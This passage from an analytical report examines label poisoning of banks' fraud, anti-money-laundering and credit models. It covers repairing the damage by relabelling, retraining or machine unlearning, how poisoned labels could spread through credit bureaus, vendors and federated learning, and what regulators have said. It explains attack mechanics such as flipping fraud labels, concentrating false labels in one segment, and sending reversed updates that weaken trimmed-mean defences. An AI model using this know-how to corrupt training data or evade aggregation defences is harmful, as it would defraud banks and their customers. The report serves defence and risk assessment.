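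Paladini and colleagues propose a different way to keep missed frauds from misleading the next model. They alter randomly chosen genuine transfers to resemble frauds, find the ones the bank's model misses, and train a new model with those labelled as fraud. In their simulations, when criminals lacked full knowledge of the system, this sometimes stopped the attack completely. In less successful cases, it cut the average amount stolen by 32 to 96 percent. The exception was the active-learning system, where it helped less and sometimes made matters worse. False positives rose by 13 to 83 percent, depending on the model. The method assumes that the training data were clean before the attack and that the bank can guess what missed frauds look like, so it is better at preventing this loop than at repairing existing damage.

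Reviewing unflagged cases is useful only if the bank acts on what it finds. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts from its monitoring systems to suit its staffing, among other failings that lasted from about 2009 until 2014. In a February 2018 penalty assessment, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, blamed the bank for devoting too few resources to AML. The bank had only 32 AML investigators even when its assets exceeded $340 billion, according to another Department of Justice filing. Some employees knew from internal tests that the bank was failing to report large numbers of suspicious transactions, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012. The case shows that a large bank can miss laundering for years, even when its own staff have evidence of the problem. It was not a poisoning attack, however, and the sources do not mention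 the bank training a model on the missed cases.

### Restoring labels and retraining

A bank with clean records can repair the model fairly easily. In Case A, where an attacker relabels 6,000 of 20,000 frauds as legitimate, the bank would use its log to restore the 6,000 labels and train a new model from scratch. A payment with a true fraud probability of 12 percent would then score 0.12 again. Many fraud teams already retrain regularly, and Paladini and colleagues treat automatic retraining as normal for modern systems. Replacing a credit model may take longer if the lender must first have the new model independently tested.

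Restoring the correct labels works better than deleting the affected records. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) points out that retraining without the bad records removes their influence completely. But deleting them leaves too few frauds in the data, as with the flagged records discussed earlier. In Case A, deleting exactly the 6,000 relabelled frauds would raise the score of a payment with a 12 percent fraud probability only from 0.084 to 0.087, still below the threshold of 0.10. The bank has no reason to delete a record it knows is mislabelled, because there are only two classes and the other label must be right.

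A bank can undo much of the damage by correcting only some of the false labels. In the gift-card attack, 80 percent of the segment's frauds have false labels, so a payment needs a true fraud probability of 50 percent to reach the threshold. If the bank corrected a random half of the 6,000 false labels, the required probability would fall to about 17 percent. Correcting the other half would bring it back to 10 percent.

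Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, found a similar gradual improvement in image classifiers. In one test they swapped half the labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs, then removed the share of swapped records that a developer was assumed to have found and retrained the model. Accuracy on the two classes rose steadily as that share grew. But after a backdoor attack, which altered the images as well as the labels in 1 percent of the data, retraining brought no improvement until the developer had found at least 80 percent of the altered images.

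*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) summarises this research as showing that existing methods degrade rapidly when developers have identified less than 80 percent of the manipulated data. That figure fits the backdoor test, where a few remaining examples kept the trigger working, but it is too pessimistic for retraining after label-only changes.

### Machine unlearning

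Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of certain records from a trained model without retraining it. Researchers developed it mainly for people who want their personal data deleted, and the usual aim is a model like one retrained without those records. Even perfect unlearning of this kind would therefore give the bank in Case A a score of 0.087 instead of 0.12. Some methods go further and push the model away from the false label, which in a two-class problem means towards the right one.

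*Forget or Fine-tune?* (de Santana and Cordeiro, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence on label errors. It compares five unlearning methods on images. One test used about 310,000 photographs of food, roughly 20 percent of them wrongly labelled. The original model was 71.3 percent accurate, and retraining without the known errors raised this to 74.2 percent in 422 minutes. The best unlearning method, which gave the known errors random labels and then trained the model a little further, reached 73.1 percent in 41 minutes. The researchers ran each method only once on these photographs. In separate tests with artificial errors, unlearning still helped when they had identified only a quarter of the wrong labels, but they did not test what happens if some of the "errors" are really correct.

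Other results are less encouraging. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* tested seven methods on image and language models. None could undo all the attacks, even when given every poisoned record and a fairly large computing budget. Some of those attacks altered features and left the labels correct, so the result doesn't apply directly to flipped labels. *MUBox* (2025) did test flipped labels, again assuming that the developer knew which ones they were. One method preserved the model's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 images but not when unlearning 5,000. Goel and colleagues tested selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the parts of a network most affected by the bad data. It could remove a backdoor with only 10 percent of the altered images identified, but it did not help with swapped labels, probably because their influence was spread throughout the network.

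Graph models, which AML teams can use to score linked accounts, may need their own methods for removing the effects of manipulated data. Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found in *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* that existing graph methods failed even when all the manipulated data had been identified. With only 5 percent identified, their new method performed nearly as well as a model trained on fully corrected data. It also did better than retraining without the identified records, because retraining leaves the other 95 percent in place.

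For most banks, retraining is still the better choice. Unlearning mainly saves computing time, and even for the food photographs a full retraining took only about seven hours. The methods in these experiments adjust neural networks, so a bank could not apply them directly to boosted trees. Unlearning could be more useful to a bank that no longer has the training data or bought the model from a supplier. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) addresses that situation by using a small set of examples with the same type of error as the original training data. The method recovered a large part of the accuracy lost to wrong labels, but someone still has to work out what type of error the attacker introduced.

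### Reviewing past decisions

Repairing a model doesn't undo its earlier decisions, some of which have created new false labels. Suppose there are 1,000 launderers a year in the toy model, and an attacker changes 750 of their labels, which leaves k at 0.25. Over the next three years the bank misses 800, 1,000 and 1,000 launderers and records all 2,800 as legitimate. Investigators can use the bank's log to find the 750 changed labels but not the 2,800 new false ones, because nobody changed those.

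The bank can still use the restored labels to find many of the missed cases. A model trained on the year with the 750 corrections would again detect 80 percent of launderers, and running it on the next three years of transactions would flag about 2,200 of the 2,800 missed cases. Investigators would have to separate these cases from many false alarms, and the bank would report them to the authorities years late. About 600 false labels would remain, all on launderers with clean scores below 0.2. The search would find fewer cases if launderers had changed their methods since the year of the restored data.

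In Case A, the bank could compare the repaired model's decisions with the poisoned model's and review only the payments on which they differ. Out of a million similar payments, it would review the 50,000 with a true fraud probability of 12 percent, about 6,000 of which are frauds. Cardholders will already have reported many of these frauds. The bank can correct the labels more easily than it can recover the money. Paladini and colleagues cite an estimate that financial institutions recover less than a quarter of their fraud losses.

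A lender can likewise rescore its refused applications and invite the bakers it should have accepted to reapply. It will never know how they would have repaid the original loans, and some may have borrowed elsewhere or closed. If any take out new loans, the lender will again receive real outcomes for bakeries, although the final ones may take years.

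## Whether the harm can spread between institutions

Systemic risk is the risk that a disturbance impairs the financial system's services widely enough to harm the wider economy. Many people and businesses would have to find it hard to borrow, make payments or insure themselves. A poisoned model could cost one bank a lot of money without having this effect, if its competitors carried on as before. Several firms that relied on the same false labels might all make the same mistake, but that would not be systemic either if each could easily absorb its own loss.

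### The claim and its premises

Zeng and colleagues describe label-level poisoning in credit scoring, transaction prediction and AML as "elevating systemic risk". They support this with the trading and insurance experiments described earlier, each of which damaged a single model. They also write that random label flips can cause "systemic failures", but the phrase there seems to mean widespread failure within a single model. Their sections on poisoning contain no measurement of errors or losses across several institutions.

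The paper's comparison table gives label changes a medium "systemic risk priority", compared with high for feature changes and very high for injected records. The paper ranks injected records highest mainly because an attacker needs few of them and can use them to shift an automated approval model gradually. Both reasons concern the risk to a single model and don't explain how the harm would spread to another firm.

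The claim could still be true. It would need five premises:

1. Firms share labels, models or suppliers.
2. A corrupted label reaches several of these firms.
3. The firms' errors coincide.
4. The errors last.
5. The losses, or the loss of trust, are large enough to impair the system.

### Credit bureaus and fraud-data consortia

Lenders send payment histories to credit bureaus, which sell reports and scores back to lenders. A false record at a bureau can mislead another lender that uses it as a feature, but only about the one borrower it describes. If a scoring company uses the record as a label to train a model, the model may misjudge similar borrowers at every lender that buys the score.

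Many lenders use the same few credit scores. In 2022 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, approved two newer scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, for the loans these companies buy. Having more than one approved score makes lenders less dependent on one company's model, but it offers less protection against false records because the scoring companies draw on the same bureaus' files.

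A credit bureau can pass an error on to many lenders at once. In March and April 2022, Equifax, one of the three large American bureaus, sent lenders wrong scores for about three weeks because of a coding mistake. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores changed by 25 points or more. The mistake was accidental and affected features, such as the age of a person's oldest account, rather than labels. The incident also shows that the credit market can keep working despite such an error.

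Pooling records spreads the effect of false labels to more lenders, but also dilutes it. In the earlier example, an attacker relabelled 80 of the 100 defaults among a lender's 1,000 restaurant loans, which lowered the recorded default rate from 10 to 2 percent. If ten such lenders send their records to a bureau and only one has false labels, the pool contains 10,000 restaurant loans and 1,000 defaults, so the 80 false labels lower the recorded rate only to 9.2 percent. All ten lenders get a slightly wrong score, whereas a model trained only on the affected lender's records would be badly wrong. To lower the pooled rate to 2 percent, the attacker would have to change 800 labels, either at several lenders or in the bureau's own database.

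Fraud-data consortia, in which banks pool their confirmed frauds, dilute false labels in the same way, but only if many members see the same kind of fraud. Suppose one bank contributes 10 percent of a consortium's gift-card frauds, and 80 percent of those it contributes have false labels. Then 8 percent of the pooled gift-card frauds have false labels. At a threshold of 0.10, a gift-card payment would need a true fraud probability of 10.9 percent before members flagged it, barely more than the intended 10 percent. If that bank contributed 90 percent of the gift-card frauds, 72 percent of the pooled labels would be false, and the payment would need a probability of about 36 percent. Every member using the pooled model would then miss many frauds it meant to stop.

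One change is therefore most likely to do serious harm at many firms if it is made in the shared database, or at a member that supplies most of the cases of some type. However, a bureau has more to lose from false records than a single lender does, and lenders and borrowers who know the truth about a loan can dispute the bureau's record of it. Borrowers have good reason to dispute a false default, but anyone who benefits from a false "repaid" label has no reason to report it, so only the lender is likely to correct it.

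### Vendor models and borrowed decisions

If a vendor sells one fraud model to fifty banks and someone alters the labels it was trained on, all fifty banks receive the same poisoned model. An opinion article in ITWeb argues more generally against banks relying on a common model, because a weakness in it may be exploitable at every bank, whereas criminals have to find a separate weakness at each bank when models and controls differ. The article gives no data on how similar banks' models are.

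Banks that buy the same product may end up using different models, because each bank may retrain the vendor's model on its own cases, add its own rules and choose its own threshold. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) notes that some firms describe a vendor model they have modified as "third-party" and others call it "internally developed". The board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gives this as an example of why surveys of AI use are hard to compare. A count of shared vendor models could be too high or too low depending on which term firms choose.

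Transaction foundation models are a newer kind of shared model. They learn general patterns from a very large number of payments, and a bank then uses its own labels to adapt them to a task such as fraud detection. In the first stage, the model usually learns to predict parts of the payment records, such as the next merchant or amount, so there are no fraud labels to flip. False labels at one bank therefore affect only that bank's model, unless a vendor adapts the model for all its clients. Altering the payment records used in the first stage, which is feature poisoning rather than label poisoning, could affect every user.

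One firm's decision can also become another firm's data. Suppose a poisoned AML model leads a bank to close a customer's account, and the bank warns others through a shared database. If those banks then label the customer "suspicious" in their own records, later models will learn from several labels that all come from one error, and the agreement between banks will look like independent confirmation. Credit files limit this effect somewhat, because in Britain and the United States they show that a lender checked an applicant but not that it refused the loan. Several checks in a short time can still lower a score, so an applicant refused by one poisoned model may look a little riskier to the next lender.

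Banks may also come to share a source of labels. FIS offers its AML agent to all US banks, so a recurring error in the agent's recommendations could appear in the alert dispositions of every bank that accepts them. Such errors would be label noise unless someone had tampered with the agent. The analysts who review the recommendations are a safeguard only if they sometimes disagree with them.

### Federated learning

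In federated learning, a dishonest bank contributes directly to the model that other banks use. The usual method, federated averaging, works in rounds. A central server sends every member the current model. Each member trains it a little further on its own cases and labels, then sends back the changes to the model's weights. The server averages these changes, usually giving more influence to members with more records, and starts the next round.

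The survey *The Role of Federated Learning in Improving Financial Security* (2025) presents federated learning as a possible way for banks to train AML models together without exposing customers' data. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026) gives the clearest sign that one member's labels can shape other members' decisions. Each institution's own data contained only some types of fraud. After training together, the institutions achieved an F1 score above 0.94 on types of fraud absent from their own data. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect model scores 1.

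That experiment involved no attack, but the same dependence could help an attacker. If only one bank has examples of a type of fraud and labels them "legitimate", the other members have no cases to contradict it. Federation helps banks most when one member holds nearly all the examples, which is also when that member's false labels would have the most influence.

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) points out that a dishonest member can flip labels without knowing the other members' data, the model's architecture or its loss function. However, the flips may have little effect. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested an attack meant to make a shared image classifier mistake circles for donuts. The attack was ineffective with one dishonest member, which held only 31 of the 1,381 training images of circles, or about 2 percent. It worked only when the attackers relabelled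 most of the circles. The number of dishonest members mattered only through the share of circles they held, which agrees with the consortium example above.

A second experiment, in *BRFID* (2026), tested network intrusion detection with only three members. One member relabelled attacks as harmless traffic and contributed 100 decision trees to a shared model, while the two honest members contributed 200. The shared model still performed well. A simple majority vote would explain this, because 151 of the 200 honest trees are enough to flag an attack even when all 100 corrupted trees call it harmless. But an attack that only 120 honest trees recognise would get through, although the honest trees would have caught it on their own. The harm should therefore fall mostly on cases that divide the honest trees, and an overall score may hardly reflect it.

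*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) comes closer to finance but doesn't flip labels. It simulated 20 institutions on 12,000 artificial records designed to resemble fraud or clinical-risk data. Five of the institutions each computed an honest update, then reversed its direction and doubled its size before sending it. The shared model's F1 score was 0.030, compared with 0.722 when all 20 were honest. Its accuracy was 67.7 percent, slightly below the roughly 70 percent a model would get by never flagging anything.

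This attack is strong because it doubles the dishonest updates. If each honest institution's update counts as +1 and each dishonest one's as −2, the average of 15 honest and 5 dishonest updates is (15 − 10)/20, or 0.25. The model still moves in the right direction, but only a quarter as fast. Progress stops when a third of the members are dishonest, and beyond that the model gets worse each round. This fits Nayak's results, in which accuracy stayed close to normal when fewer than about 20 percent of members were dishonest and dropped to 32 percent when 35 percent were. A member that only flips labels can't double its influence, so the experiment probably overstates what label poisoning could do. The experiment's base rate of 30 percent is also far above that of real fraud data.

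The server can reduce the effect of malicious updates by using a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values for each weight and averages the rest. In the same simulation, this raised F1 to 0.393, still well below normal. When Nayak also had members add random noise to their updates to protect customers' privacy, F1 fell to 0.119, because the noise made it harder to tell malicious updates from legitimate ones. Banks that add such noise may therefore get less protection from the trimmed mean.

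Removing outliers could also discard honest updates that are unusual because only one member bank has seen a new kind of fraud. The group would then lose the main benefit seen in the payment-fraud experiment. Zeng and colleagues also warn that members' data differ so much in financial consortia that small malicious changes can pass for ordinary variation.

None of these experiments flips labels in federated fraud or AML detection, and published tests like that are rare, if any exist. The survey's strongest examples of attacks on federated models alter the model updates instead. One reduced shared models to random guessing on five benchmarks, despite the trimmed mean and another defence. A dishonest bank that wanted to harm other members would probably alter its updates rather than flip its labels. But an intruder who had reached a bank's case-management tool and not its training software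 could change only the labels.

### Whether the errors would coincide

A faulty score used by several firms can change the decisions of only some of them. Suppose false labels cause a bureau's score to put the default risk of restaurants at 2 percent instead of the true 10 percent. A lender that accepts risks up to 5 percent starts lending to restaurants. A lender with a 12 percent limit keeps lending to them but may now charge too little interest, and a lender with a 1 percent limit still refuses them.

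Research on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many firms rely on the same system, partly supports the concern that harm can spread between institutions. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed mathematically in 2021 that competing employers can make worse choices overall when they all select applicants with the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each would have used alone. In 2022, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues found that models trained on shared data were more likely to fail the same people. Their results for models built on a shared foundation model were mixed and depended on how developers adapted it. Neither paper tested poisoned labels, but the finding on shared training data is the most relevant to institutions that get labels from a common source.

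According to the Financial Stability Board, there is still little empirical evidence that correlations caused by AI affect financial market outcomes, and authorities cannot directly measure how firms' models interact. Only a few of the authorities that answered its survey collect data on the subject. The Board does cite a working paper that links ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, price variance and the gap between buying and selling prices, so a single outside service may affect many investors at once. A poisoned label has a narrower effect than an outage, because it changes only the scores of similar cases rather than removing a service for everyone at once.

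A numerical example shows why a common cause matters. Suppose each of ten lenders has a 3 percent chance of having a poisoned model in a given year. Compare a case where the attacks are independent with one where all ten lenders use the same supplier, which has a 3 percent chance of sending all of them poisoned labels.

| Outcome in one year | Independent attacks | One common supplier |
|---|---|---|
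| Expected number of poisoned lenders | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| No lender poisoned | 73.7 percent | 97 percent |
| Two or more poisoned | 3.5 percent | 3 percent |
| Three or more poisoned | 0.3 percent | 3 percent |
| All ten poisoned | About 6 in 10 quadrillion | 3 percent |

The average is 0.3 failures a year in both cases, whether ten lenders each have a separate 3 percent chance of failing or there is a 3 percent chance that all ten fail together. The danger of a common supplier is that all ten can fail in the same year. A common supplier also makes years without any failure more frequent, so a supervisor who counted only the years with a failure would think that the lenders sharing a supplier were safer.

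Checks at each lender would reduce the danger. If every lender had an independent 50 percent chance of spotting the false labels before using them, the chance of all ten failing together would drop from 3 percent to 0.003 percent, but the chance of at least five failing would still be 1.9 percent. The checks may not be independent, though. If all ten lenders test the model on outcomes from the same supplier, their test data contain the same false labels, and either all the lenders notice the problem or none does.

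The 3 percent is invented, because there is no confirmed case of label poisoning in finance from which to estimate a real figure. A supplier might be better or worse protected than its clients. A shared supplier is also a more attractive target, so it could be more likely to be attacked than any one lender.

### Whether shared errors would last longer

As earlier examples showed, a model's own decisions can stop a firm from correcting false labels. Sharing labels also makes errors harder to find by comparing firms. If false labels affect only one of ten card issuers, its recorded gift-card fraud rate will look strangely low next to the other nine. But if all ten take the false labels from the same source, their rates will agree and the comparison will give nobody a reason to investigate.

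Correcting the error may also take longer when the firm that finds it doesn't own the labels. A lender that discovers a wrong bureau record has to persuade the bureau to change it, and the bureau has to tell its other customers, some of whom will have copied the record into their own training data. Each firm must then retrain and test its model, unless the supplier maintains the model for everyone.

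On the other hand, a supplier that maintains the model can repair it once for all its clients, while ten banks with ten separately poisoned models would need ten investigations. Firms also learn outcomes at different speeds, so a bank that receives customer complaints quickly may warn the rest within weeks. This helps most with payment fraud. In AML, all the banks may lack outside feedback, and adding more banks doesn't provide it.

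Zeng and colleagues say that hidden triggers can stay in a federated model after the dishonest member has left. The effect of ordinary flipped labels should fade sooner if the remaining members keep training the model on correctly labelled cases of the same type. If only the departed member supplied cases of that type, the others have no data to correct the model with.

### Whether the losses would be large enough

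Suppose poisoned labels lead a lender to misjudge 5 percent of a £100 billion loan book, or £5 billion of loans. These loans default at 6 percent instead of the expected 3 percent, so an extra £150 million defaults. If the lender loses half of each defaulted loan, the extra loss is £75 million. That would be serious for the managers responsible, but it is only 0.075 percent of the loan book.

If the lender has £5 billion of capital to absorb losses, the error uses up 1.5 percent of it. To lose all £5 billion at the same recovery rate, the lender would need an extra £10 billion of defaults, which is twice the value of all the affected loans. Even if every loan in the segment defaulted, the extra loss would be about £2.4 billion. If ten such lenders made the same mistake, they would lose £750 million between them, but each would still lose only 1.5 percent of its capital and be no closer to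 failure than if it had made the mistake alone.

A loss of this size could matter more if something amplified it. Before the 2008 crisis, many lenders and investors underestimated the risk of American mortgages. The losses spread partly because banks and other firms had borrowed heavily, often for short periods, to hold assets whose value depended on those mortgages. When their lenders wanted the money back, these firms had to sell the assets, which pushed prices down further. Poisoned labels could in principle contribute to a similar shared misjudgement, but the loans involved would have to be a large part of the market.

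An attacker who wanted to cause losses of several billion pounds at many banks would find it hard to stay hidden. An attack is easiest to hide in a segment too small to change a bank's overall figures, but a small segment also limits the loss. To cause losses on that scale, the attacker would have to corrupt the labels of large, closely watched portfolios. The attacker would have the most time to do this in credit, but mortgage lenders track arrears closely and can check their labels against the cash they receive.

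Fraud and money laundering lead to smaller or different losses. In simulations by Paladini and colleagues, criminals with full knowledge of a bank's model stole at most about €1 million from 30 victims in two months. Organised groups could attack many more customers, but that would also lead to more complaints. A bank that misses laundering usually loses no money on the transactions. If many banks missed it for years, the public could suffer great harm and the banks could face heavy fines, but people could still borrow and make payments.

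Financial services can also break down without large losses. In Case B of the running example, where an attacker flips 5 percent of the labels in each class, the number of flagged payments rises from 60,000 to 110,000 per million. Banks that automatically blocked every flagged payment would stop an extra 50,000 per million, 47,000 of them genuine. If this happened at every large bank on the same day, about one additional payment in twenty would fail. But customers would notice within hours, and the banks could go back to their previous models. Wrongly refused loans are harder to notice. If every lender stopped lending to bakeries, the error might last for years and ruin some sound businesses, but one trade's loss of credit would not impair the whole system.

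Loss of trust is the most plausible way for a modest attack to do disproportionate harm. If a credit bureau admitted that someone had altered an unknown number of its default records, lenders couldn't tell which records were false, and some might stop using its scores until the bureau had checked them. Loans could become slow or hard to get, even if the attacker had changed only a few thousand labels. A believable claim of tampering could have a similar effect even if no labels had been changed.

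In such a case, lenders could turn to other bureaus, their own payment records or manual decisions. The Equifax mistake, which became public months after it ended, led to complaints and lawsuits, but lenders did not widely abandon credit scores. Because that error and its end date were known, it is only a partial guide to how lenders would react to deliberate tampering. A bureau that could rebuild every label from protected logs could quickly show which records were sound, which would probably do more to contain a panic than any improvement to the model.

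### What the official bodies have said

In its October 2025 report, the Financial Stability Board suggests that authorities count AI-related cyber-attacks on the financial sector by type, with data and model poisoning as one type. It defines poisoning in a footnote as attackers manipulating training data or model weights, which would include flipping labels. The board doesn't estimate how often this happens or how much damage it could do.

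Elsewhere in the report, the board suggests counting how many institutions use each popular pre-trained model or source of training data. That count is needed to judge whether firms share models or data that an attacker might corrupt. But the board proposes using it to monitor correlated behaviour in markets, and a separate count of poisoning attacks to monitor cyber risk. It doesn't propose an indicator that combines the two, such as the number of lenders that train on one bureau's labels. Its survey also found that monitoring was at an early stage. The survey drew 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half the respondents collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often.

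In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, came closer to the credit argument. It warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and so misprice or misallocate credit. Such weaknesses need not come from an attack, and most modelling mistakes have other causes.

In 2026 the official warnings shifted mainly to attackers' use of AI. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) covers two reports published on 7 July. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, said that the most advanced AI models would probably strengthen cyber defences eventually, but would help attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster in the short to medium term. It was also concerned that the leading AI companies are outside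 the EU. The Bank of England made a similar argument about cyber-attacks in its half-yearly financial stability report.

In August, Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, warned about the most advanced AI models and said that markets were vulnerable to a disorderly correction. Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, reports that the letter also raised concerns about confidence in the system as a whole and the concentration of outside providers. Both concerns would apply if a bureau's or vendor's labels were poisoned, but the warning is about cyber-attacks in general. An intruder with better tools might well reach a shared label database, but could also steal the data, demand a ransom or shut the service down, as criminals already do.

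The Financial Stability Board also published a consultation draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) in June and the final version on 15 October. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) describes twelve recommended practices, including choosing suitable technology and governing data well. The risks it quotes from the final version are models that are hard to explain, software agents that act outside their limits, and faster and larger cyber-attacks. Good data governance would help against false labels, whether deliberate or accidental.

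The International Monetary Fund's main contribution to the 2025 report was an October 2024 study of AI in capital markets, so it bears more on trading than on credit or fraud labels. The Bank for International Settlements hosts a committee that monitors AI in payments, among other innovations. That work could eventually cover shared fraud models, but such monitoring is not evidence that poisoned labels threaten the system.
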